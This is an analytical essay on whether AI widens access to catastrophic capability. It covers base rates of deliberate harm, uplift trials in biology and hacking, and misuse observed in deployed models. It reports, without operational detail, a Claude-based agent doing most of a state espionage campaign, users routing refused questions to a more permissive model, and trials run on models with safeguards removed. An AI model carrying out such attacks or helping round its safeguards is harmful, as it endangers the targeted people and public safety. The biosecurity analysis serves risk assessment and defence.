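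The world had about 300,000 airline pilots by the late 2010s, and fewer before. A rough average of 200,000 from 1980 to 2025 gives about nine million pilot-years, or about one deliberate crash for every 1.5 million pilot-years. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in four million to one in 700,000. Sotos's guess of one in a million falls within that range, though it was for an act much worse than crashing a plane.

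If a million people had the means to start a pandemic and used them at the rate at which pilots deliberately crash planes, there would be about two attempts every three years. Two differences suggest a lower rate for pandemics. A pilot can crash a plane within minutes, whereas months of laboratory work leave time for second thoughts. Most of these pilots also probably wanted above all to die, and the passengers died because they were on board. Other differences suggest a higher rate, since nobody vets the general public and a person working alone at home has no colleague present to intervene.

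Vetting also sometimes fails. Andreas Lubitz, who crashed the Germanwings plane, hid from his employer that doctors had declared him unfit to work. He locked the captain out of the cockpit using the kind of reinforced door that airlines installed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out.

The pilots' rate applies only to people who wanted to fly for a living. Four of the hijackers in those attacks had trained as pilots in order to carry out the plot. Anyone estimating risk from the conduct of existing experts would miss people like them.

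### How little silence proves

Nobody outside government has caused a disaster anywhere near Bostrom's threshold. It is tempting to conclude that capable people don't do such things, but statistics allows a much weaker conclusion. Suppose that each capable person has the same chance p of causing such a disaster in any year:

1. The chance of no disaster in N person-years is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small.
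2. Values of p that would make this chance less than 5 per cent are hard to reconcile with a quiet record.
3. The chance equals 5 per cent when pN is about 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound on p is about 3/N.

For illustration, suppose that 10,000 people have been capable for 30 years. That is 300,000 person-years, so the upper bound is one in 100,000 a year. A million capable people could then cause as many as ten disasters a year without contradicting anything in the record. The bound depends heavily on how many people were really capable:

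| Capable people, over 30 quiet years | Upper bound per person per year | Most disasters a year among a million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One in 10,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | One in 100,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | One in a million | 1 |

The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but we can't tell from the record. To rule out a rate above one disaster a century among a million people, those 10,000 capable people would have to stay peaceful for 30,000 years.

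The same arithmetic applies to governments. Nuclear states have gone roughly 500 state-years since 1945 without launching a nuclear attack. That record is consistent with a risk of up to 0.6 per cent a year for each state, or up to about 5 per cent a year that at least one of the nine attacks.

Even these bounds may be too optimistic, because the formula, like Sotos's model, treats each year as independent. If willingness to attack is a stable trait, the bound is instead 3 in 10,000 people, so a million newcomers could include up to 300 attackers. The formula also assumes that the newcomers resemble the experts, which Amodei disputes.

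Failed attacks can also go unnoticed. Aum Shinrikyo sprayed biological agents in Tokyo several times, but outsiders learned of it only after the cult's sarin attack on the subway succeeded. Other groups may have tried and failed undetected. If so, attempts are more common than the record suggests, and they would suddenly become visible if a tool raised their success rate.

Habits of violence can also change without any change in technology. Amodei observes that serial killing was common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings later became more common, apparently because killers copied one another. Similarly, millions of people could have driven a truck into a crowd at any time in the twentieth century, but very few did. A wave of such attacks began in the 2010s, including one in Nice in 2016 in which the driver killed 86 people. An analyst in 2005 could have cited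 billions of driver-years as evidence that the risk was negligible.

### The sceptics' reading

Sceptics argue from the same history that experts have exaggerated the danger for thirty years. After Aum's attack, several senior American politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. When *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisited those predictions, about 25 years after the cult was active, no attack on the scale they feared had occurred.

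That is a fair criticism of people who thought an attack was nearly certain, but a weaker one of people who thought the odds were even. If the chance of an attack had been 50 per cent in each decade, there would still have been about an 18 per cent chance of going 25 years without one.

The sceptics' better evidence is that violent people usually choose other weapons. Attempts at mass killing with biological weapons are rare, and most of them fail. Breivik praised anthrax in his manifesto, but there is no evidence that he had any, and he killed with a fertiliser bomb and guns. Al-Qaeda had a biological weapons programme, yet its deadliest attack used passenger planes hijacked with knives. Even Aum turned to chemical weapons when its biological ones failed. Its leader, Asahara, reportedly decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

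Simple weapons are reliable and quick, and attackers can aim them, which is hard to do with a disease. These advantages would remain even if AI made the laboratory work easy, so some of the sceptics' reasons for reassurance should still hold. The advantages matter less to a group like Aum, which wanted the apocalypse and expected to survive it.

But attackers prefer simple weapons partly because the others are difficult. Aum gave up on biological weapons because it couldn't get them to work, and Cronin's groups adopted dynamite and the Kalashnikov once these had become cheap and simple. If a tool made a much more destructive weapon cheap and simple too, the preference that sceptics find reassuring would give at least some attackers a reason to choose that weapon.

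## Controlled trials of whether AI spreads dangerous skills

Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and several years, but still could not make a biological weapon work. If AI can supply the practical help the cult lacked, the cult's failure is a poor guide to what similar groups could do in future. Researchers use uplift trials to study whether AI can supply that help.

### How an uplift trial works

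The organisers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give them all the same task. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use AI. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in everything else, so if the AI group does better by more than luck would explain, AI is the likely cause.

The trials need a group with only internet access because most biological knowledge is already public, so people who succeed with AI might have succeeded without it. In the largest laboratory trial, the organisers also blocked email and messaging for everyone. This made it easier to isolate the effect of AI, but a real attacker could ask other people for help.

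Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they give them a harmless task that requires similar skills. The task usually leaves out obtaining materials, equipping a laboratory and avoiding the police, and it may be easier than making a weapon. A trial can therefore measure how much AI improves particular skills, but not how many people could carry out an attack.

Volunteers also lack an attacker's motives and stop when the trial ends, whereas Aum Shinrikyo kept trying for years. Some trials use models with the safeguards switched off, so their results apply to people who have got round the safeguards or have an equally good open-weight model, and overstate how much help an ordinary customer would get.

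### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative trial so far, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The trial recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. Four in five were undergraduates and half were studying a biological science, so they were new to laboratory work but not necessarily to biology.

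The volunteers could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to choose the methods, equipment and materials themselves. The 77 people in the AI group could use the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered, without safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

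The five tasks cover much of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many volunteers completed all three core tasks. They worked with a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, describes this virus as generally simpler to build than influenza.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
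| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks. Many experts had expected AI to help much more.

With so few successes, the estimate is very uncertain. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, and at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices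 could do, but it does little to show that they made no difference.

Other measures suggest that AI may have helped modestly. Using a statistical model that combined all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the test they had planned. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps into which they divided the work, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because anyone who reaches a late step also counts at every earlier one.

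The clearest gain was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 per cent of the AI group succeeded at this task, against 62.5 per cent of the others.

Over the eight weeks, volunteers with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. In the AI group, 40 per cent never uploaded an image, though a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong. But people who used AI more or uploaded more images did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the result.

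### How many people had a workable plan

The volunteers could have failed because they lacked manual skill or because their plans were wrong. Better AI would quickly fix bad plans but would help less with manual skill.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tried to separate the two. With colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND, they re-examined the AI group's transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with planning on a computer, where AI ought to be most useful. In this step, the volunteers had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a stock and a suitable method for joining them.

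By the original count, 56 of the 77 people had requested the right materials and only 12 had gone on to succeed. It looked as if most of the failures had happened at the bench. But many people had requested several materials, of which only some were right, and then used the wrong ones. Going by each person's last attempt, the new count was:

- 60 people requested any materials
- 33 of them used the right ones
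- 29 of those also used a suitable method
- 12 of those succeeded

So as many as 41 per cent of the people who reached the bench with a workable plan succeeded, about twice the rate that the original count implied. The transcripts showed that the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that these mistakes, as well as a lack of hands-on skill, may explain part of the low uplift.

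That persuasively explains why so few people in the AI group succeeded, but it explains the null result less completely, because that result compares two groups. The internet group had no AI to mislead it and did about equally well on the DNA task, so its members must have made plenty of mistakes of their own. The 41 per cent is also probably too high for novices in general, because people who plan carefully may also work carefully. Even among the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 failed.

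The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly written questions much better. In one comparison, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong materials and method, while a 2026 model got both right. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore expect that a repeat of the trial could find greater uplift. This seems likely for the DNA task, but the effect on the whole workflow would depend on the later steps, since 82 per cent of the AI group also failed to produce the virus.

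### Larger gains on a computer

AI helps novices much more when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on difficult problems from eight collections of biology tests, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten volunteers from subjects such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, with scientific or technical training and some programming experience, worked either only with AI or only without it.

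The odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 4.16 times as high for novices with AI as for novices without it, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy more than tripled, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, but novices with AI were still wrong more than four times in five.

On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without, while experts without AI scored 22 per cent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to them.

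AI alone often did even better than novices using it. On a molecular biology test it scored 49 per cent, while the novices scored 25 per cent. The volunteers seem to have asked poor questions or overruled good answers. A trial can therefore understate how much a model helps somebody who uses it well. On one very hard general exam, however, people with AI scored 28 per cent and the best model alone scored 21 per cent.

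Novices would not necessarily do best by simply following the model's instructions, because they can't easily tell when it is wrong. The AI-assisted volunteers in Zhang and colleagues' study were right only about 45 per cent of the time when they said they were completely certain. A confident mistake can waste weeks in a laboratory, whereas in a test it loses only one mark.

AI gave no advantage on one set of problems, for which the organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper. The internet group scored 58 per cent and the AI group 53. Some of AI's benefit on other problems may therefore have come from finding the right source, which helps less if a person already has it.

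### Trials of written plans

In the earliest trials, people wrote plans. RAND (2024) tested models from 2023 and found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with AI and those written with the internet alone. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, published the same year, involved 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Both groups did slightly better with AI, but chance could explain the difference. These studies are reasonable evidence about the models of their day, but almost none about current ones.

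Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with Claude 4 models scored much higher than the internet group and made far fewer critical errors. Better models are probably the main reason the results changed after 2023, but the trial designs also differed. Anthropic removed its models' safeguards, whereas RAND's volunteers used public models that sometimes refused to answer.

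Anthropic has since tested people with more training. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report released with the model in 2026, describes two trials with PhD-level biologists who had no expertise in weapons. In one, they wrote a detailed protocol for a virology task. Those with AI earned about 64% of the available marks, against 37% for those with only the internet. *Section 2*, from a set of outside notes on the card, puts the average number of critical failures at 4.3 with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Participants using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than those using the newer Opus 4.6, which suggests that a difference of one failure could easily be noise.

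In the other trial, the biologists planned a catastrophic attack. *CB Threat Models*, from the same notes, reports that the expert graders found no plan that was both credible and greatly improved by the model.

An improvement in a written plan matters only if the remaining errors can be fixed. A plan with four fatal flaws instead of seven still fails. But a real attacker could find and correct these flaws by trial and error, and would have fewer left to find.

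### Does tacit knowledge still protect us?

Many biologists have taken comfort from the amount of tacit knowledge, or practical know-how, that laboratory work requires. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together skills that differ enormously in difficulty. Writing with SecureBio colleagues, they estimate how long each takes to learn:

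| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to new conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills, which many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and thousands of students, some still at school, compete every year to engineer new biological systems.

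The trials partly support them. Growing human cells was supposed to depend on sterile technique and a trained eye, which students normally learn from a mentor, but more than half of Hong's internet group managed it with no teacher and no AI. A 2024 Anthropic pilot with eight people found no sign that AI helped with basic laboratory tasks, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory compared employees with no laboratory experience, some using OpenAI's o1 model and some working without it. The results slightly favoured AI, but the pilot had only ten people, too few for a firm conclusion.

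Yet 88 per cent of Hong's internet group failed to produce a harmless virus in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped. Eight weeks may have been too short, and a determined person could take a year. The claim that the simplest dangerous route needs only basic skills is harder to assess, because outsiders can't check it without details that nobody should publish. They have to rely on the judgement of people who also work to reduce this danger.

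Whether AI can pass on tacit knowledge probably depends on the kind. Experts could put much of their judgement into words but rarely do, and AI may be good at articulating it for them. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) tested this in tutoring. Novices without guidance wrote replies to students that scored 0.84 lower than experts' replies on the study's measure. The best AI-written guidance reduced the gap to about zero, while the experts' own explanations reduced it to 0.43. The margins of error were wide, and because tutoring is done in words, the result is evidence about judgement but not about manual skill.

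Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn sterile technique better by watching it than by reading about it, which would explain why their volunteers preferred YouTube. But manual skills like this also improve with practice, whether or not AI helps. If Jia and colleagues are right that the basic techniques take weeks to learn, a lack of manual skill will delay a patient attacker but not stop one. The harder obstacle is then working out why an experiment failed, which people can ask an AI model about.

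### Novices or people with some training?

Most of these trials recruited novices, partly because there are so many of them. AI could probably bring someone with a biology degree to a dangerous level of skill more easily than a novice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The people behind past attacks also tended to have training. A virologist led Aum's biological programme, and the FBI blamed the anthrax letters on a specialist.

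Suppose AI makes one in 10,000 of 100 million novices capable of a serious attack, and one in 100 of a million biology graduates. Each group then adds 10,000 people capable of such an attack. If the graduates gain this ability first, a trial with novices could show no effect while the number of capable people was already rising.

The evidence is contradictory on whether AI helps experts or novices more. In OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of ten for biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 for students. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people a series of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI. On the easiest complete attack, AI helped novices more, raising their completion rate by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 for technically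 skilled people. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

Either difference could have been due to chance. Task difficulty may explain the disagreement, because skilled people have little room to improve on an easy attack, and novices may be unable to use good advice on a hard biological plan. Aguirre and colleagues also found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. They think it gave people either basic skills or the motivation to keep going. If it gave them motivation, AI could remove an important barrier to real attacks, since many would-be attackers presumably give up early.

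Trials with experts are harder to run. One of the laboratory trial's senior authors explains in a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that experts are hard to recruit, that success is hard to define when the research is new, and that the work needs stricter oversight. Experts also differ so much that two small groups may not be comparable. One solution is to have each person do similar tasks with and without AI, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten of their volunteers. This works less well for a long laboratory project, because people carry what they learned in the first attempt into the second.

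### Testing models before they are out of date

Four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial, and by December 2026 the models its volunteers started with were about a year and a half old. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR's post proposes running such a trial about every six months to check whether quicker tests can be trusted. The post acknowledges that this suits only releases a developer can reverse, which rules out open-weight models.

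Developers' assessments have moved faster than the trials. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the system card for Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic already treats several models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds with known weapons. Anthropic therefore concentrates on whether its models could replace or greatly speed up experts. MCNAIR encouraged Anthropic to run more tests with human participants.

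These judgements are partly precautionary, so they don't show that a new laboratory trial would find a large effect. Much of the recent evidence comes from tests of AI working alone. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which the model did as much as it could of a simulated laboratory project. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks on interpreting raw results from routine experiments, including ambiguous images. This is close to the help Hong's volunteers needed when something went wrong.

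Tests like these are cheap to repeat, but they measure the information a model can provide, and the 2025 trials showed that novices can fail to use much of it. Many older tests have also become too easy. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks no longer distinguish one model from another, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks.

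### The most able few

An uplift trial estimates the effect of AI on an average volunteer. The access threshold depends on how many people in a population become capable, and those people may be far from average.

Suppose AI enables one novice in 1,000 to do something catastrophic. A trial with 77 people in its AI group would have only about a 7 per cent chance of including at least one of them, but a population of ten million novices would contain about 10,000. The earlier threshold calculation assumed that each capable actor has a one-in-a-million chance of attacking each year. On that assumption, the limit was 100 capable actors if every attempt succeeded, and 10,000 if defences stopped 99 per cent of attempts.

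A small average gain can also have a large effect at the top. Suppose ability follows a bell curve, and AI improves everyone's ability by 0.3 standard deviations, which is a modest amount:

| Task | People able to do it without AI | People able to do it with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (1.5 standard deviations above average) | 6.7% | 11.5% | 1.7 times |
| Extremely hard (4 standard deviations above average) | 32 in a million | 108 in a million | 3.4 times |

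A trial as large as the one Hong and colleagues ran would probably miss the first increase and could not detect the second. In a population of ten million, the second increase would add about 760 capable people.

This calculation assumes that AI helps everyone equally. The number of people at the top would grow more slowly if AI mostly helps weaker people catch up, as may have happened in the hacking trial. If AI mostly helps people who can recognise a wrong answer, that number would grow faster, but the average might hardly move because bad advice would hold the others back. Hong and colleagues looked for groups of volunteers who had benefited unusually from AI when growing cells and found none, but a trial of 153 people is too small to rule such groups out.

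The AI group would need about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those one-in-1,000 novices. It would be more practical to recruit unusually able people, such as skilled AI users and keen amateur biologists, and give them more time. That would show what AI could do for such people, though not how common they are.

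## Misuse observed in deployed AI systems

Volunteers in uplift trials have no wish to hurt anyone, but companies that run AI models on their own servers can see what real customers ask for, including customers who want to steal, spy or perhaps build weapons. The most detailed public account is Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

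### Biologists whose purpose nobody could establish

Anthropic describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. It knows of no other company that has published such evidence about its own users. It does not name the countries or institutions involved, and it withholds most of the technical detail.

| User | Work | How the safeguards responded |
|---|---|---|
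| A platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with military links | A grant application to alter a mosquito-borne virus | Blocked the original requests |
| A researcher with a credible institutional post | How bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| One customer of a reseller | A grant application on how pox viruses evade immunity | Allowed it, and Opus 5 drafted the application in about an hour |
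| A state-supported researcher | A collection of venom molecules, with painkillers as the stated aim | Mostly allowed it |
| A researcher on a national programme | Redesigning toxins on a computer | Mostly allowed it |

All the people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals can help health agencies spot a dangerous natural strain early, but it can also help someone make a dangerous strain. Most of the users hid who or where they were, but a scientist with innocent aims would have had to do the same, because Anthropic doesn't offer its models in their regions. The toxin researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague, which would be consistent with either a weapons programme or an ordinary confidentiality rule.

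Even an honest answer from the scientists might not settle the matter. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

Anthropic banned the accounts. In the first case it also worked with partners to take down the network that the platform relied on, and it shared its findings with governments and other AI companies. The platform's operator returned within days, and the platform then used another company's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse. Claude later helped edit the virus group's research papers. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that its weakest models had given mainly clerical help.

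Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It writes of today's models that "the evidence is no longer certain, and we cannot make that same assurance", but it does not say that they do provide such help. Anthropic also says that the five cases are not evidence of an imminent attack. It searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

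These cases are more relevant to state programmes than to widespread access. The users already had training, and several had laboratories, so AI may have sped up their work but did not turn amateurs into capable actors. No amateurs appear on the list, but this is only weak evidence that none have tried. Anthropic notes that people who openly state a malicious purpose are often unsophisticated, and it expects its safeguards to stop them and its staff to report them to the authorities. Such people might therefore never appear in a published case study.

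### Hacking with a team of one

Cyber attacks are much better evidence about access, because investigators can often see what the attacker achieved. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators picked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. They built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used it to search for weaknesses, write code to exploit them, steal passwords and sort the stolen data by intelligence value.

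Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and the human operators stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack. The operators broke into a small number of their targets. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so they could not simply trust its output. Anthropic predicted that less experienced groups would soon be able to attempt similar campaigns.

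By the following spring, a French-speaking activist working alone had used AI to attack 42 organisations, mainly European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and had broken into at least 14. According to Anthropic, the activist also built a search engine holding tens of millions of stolen records, which let anyone look up people linked to a political movement by name. The campaign ran for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's paying customers, so the price of AI did not limit the attacker.

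Criminals have also used AI agents to attack companies. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software company and reached the data of about 200 of its customers. Within about 34 hours the affiliate had login credentials for more than 40 corporate networks, and AI agents had done nearly all the work. A separate Chinese-speaking group, whose operators included two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations. One of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible new security flaws in a month.

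The activist's 14 successes out of 42 can't be fairly compared with the state group's few out of 30, because a political party's website is presumably easier to break into than a bank. Anthropic's claim that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier is a judgement. Nobody measured what these attackers could have done without AI, and they may already have been skilled. In the hacking trial by Aguirre and colleagues, almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The cases are therefore stronger evidence that AI replaces labour than that it replaces skill.

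AI that replaces labour still widens access, because a person who can work alone doesn't need accomplices who might lose their nerve or go to the police.

Other companies' reports suggest that this change was recent. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI described five state-linked groups that used AI for tasks such as research, translation and fixing code, and OpenAI judged that the AI gave them only limited help. In January 2025, Google found that government-backed hackers were working faster with its Gemini models but had not gained new abilities. The attacks in Anthropic's 2026 report also relied on familiar methods, including stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails, but one operator could now handle more victims, and do so faster.

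### What separates the riskiest accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding measures of how threatening the user was, how much the model contributed, and how much harm the activity did or could have done. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second.

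About two thirds of the accounts had used Claude to write malware. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and no other activity distinguished the riskiest users as clearly.

Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28), accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation. The number of hacking techniques someone used was not a much better predictor. The Chinese espionage campaign used 30 techniques and scored the maximum of 100, while dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many. Guru and colleagues conclude that the dividing line is now orchestration, meaning building a system that lets the AI carry out successive stages of an attack without waiting for instructions.

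That conclusion depends heavily on the one espionage campaign, because the standard catalogue of hacking techniques that the study used has no entry for orchestration. The score also counts the model's contribution, so people who hand more of an attack to the AI will tend to score higher even if they do no more damage. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk.

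If they are right, a count of skilled hackers would understate the number of capable actors. Building an orchestration system takes some skill, but someone who has built one can share it. Anthropic found that free software already reproduces much of what the Chinese group built, and several of the attackers in its September report used that software.

### What governments have seen

Ken McCallum, director general of the British security service MI5, said in his annual speech on 13 October 2026 that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). He said the outcome he feared had not yet happened (EconoTimes, *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*, 2026). MI5 has set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, where its staff work with technical experts from AISI and other agencies.

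Press accounts of the speech by McCallum, the head of MI5, differ on how far terrorists have got with AI. Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, reported that they were already exploiting it to improve their ability to attack. But Adler (2026), in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, quotes McCallum as describing "terrorists seeking to exploit AI to improve reconnaissance and attack methodologies", which is a much weaker claim. This is close to what he had said a year earlier, when he described would-be terrorists trying AI for weapons research and warned against hype, according to Paton Walsh (2025) in *'A new era'*.

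The publicly known terrorist uses of AI are modest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026) gives the example of an AI-generated newsreader that Islamic State supporters used for propaganda after the 2024 attack on a Russian concert hall. In January 2025 a soldier blew up a car outside a Las Vegas hotel after asking ChatGPT about explosives, according to the police. Four months later a man bombed a fertility clinic in California, and investigators found that he too had asked an AI chatbot about explosives. In both bombings the attacker was the only person who died. People have made such bombs without AI for more than a century, so AI may have made little difference.

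Government tests show AI capabilities growing faster than these cases suggest. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. In AISI's studies, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI cautioned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real work. Before that report, it had shared most of its results only with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

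### What the companies can't see

Each company sees only its own users. Anthropic could no longer see the biologists' refused questions once the platform began sending them to a competitor. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware leaves no record with any company, and people with the most to hide have the most reason to use one. Reports of misuse could therefore fall as attackers move to open models, even if misuse is increasing.

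Companies also decide what to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel it found, so they don't represent typical misuse. The 832 accounts are only those for which it had enough detail to classify what the user did. Anthropic doesn't give the total number of banned accounts or of users, so nobody can calculate from its reports what share of people with access try to misuse its models. That share is close to P, the most uncertain number in the threshold formula.

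A ban is a sign of suspicion but weak evidence of what the user could have done. Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from a region it doesn't serve, which doesn't show whether their work involved weapons. Users who hide their purpose well may never be banned.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in some of its conclusions. It argues that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, and it runs such a programme for computer security. But much of what it published is embarrassing to the company, including how quickly banned users returned, which makes its account more credible. Outsiders can also check some of the cases. One matches a method that Microsoft described in its own report in July 2026, which Russian spies used to attack hotel guests through the Wi-Fi.

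Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and security analysts build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to actual cyber attacks. The database would help identify which suspicious conversations lead to harm. It would not cover misuse of open-weight models unless investigators recovered the attacker's computer.

### Why hackers haven't brought civilisation down

Many people already have hacking tools, and AI is making them available to more. If wide access to a dangerous capability were enough to cause devastation, hacking should have caused it first.

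The damage to date is far below Bostrom's threshold. The costliest single cyber attack was probably NotPetya, malicious software that the Russian military released in 2017, which did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide. World GDP is now about $120 trillion, so halving it for more than a decade would take annual losses equal to about 6,000 such attacks. Very few deaths are known to have resulted from cyber attacks, though a London hospital trust said in 2025 that a criminal attack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to a patient's death.

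One possible reason for the attackers' restraint is their motives. Criminals want money, and an extortionist needs victims who can still pay. Spies want information and prefer to go unnoticed. Hardly any of the attackers in Anthropic's reports seem to have wanted destruction for its own sake, so their restraint doesn't show what the apocalyptic residual would do with the same tools.

Cyber attacks may be limited in how much harm they can do, because computers, unlike people, can be restored from backups. NotPetya spread from machine to machine, much as a pathogen spreads from person to person. It crippled the shipping company Maersk, which then rebuilt 45,000 computers in about ten days. Software companies can also send a fix to millions of machines within hours, whereas a vaccine takes months to develop and longer to deliver.

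If a lack of motive has kept the harm down, wider access could still bring disaster when the wrong person gets the tools. If the reason is a ceiling on the damage the tools can do, even a determined destroyer would not get far. The best evidence comes from attackers who wanted to destroy and had a government's resources. The NotPetya attackers were trying to wreck Ukrainian companies and hit the rest of the world as well, yet they had little effect on the world economy. Russian hackers also cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and engineers restored it within hours. These attacks suggest that the ceiling is real, though a state may hold back its worst weapons for fear of retaliation, and that fear would not restrain everyone.

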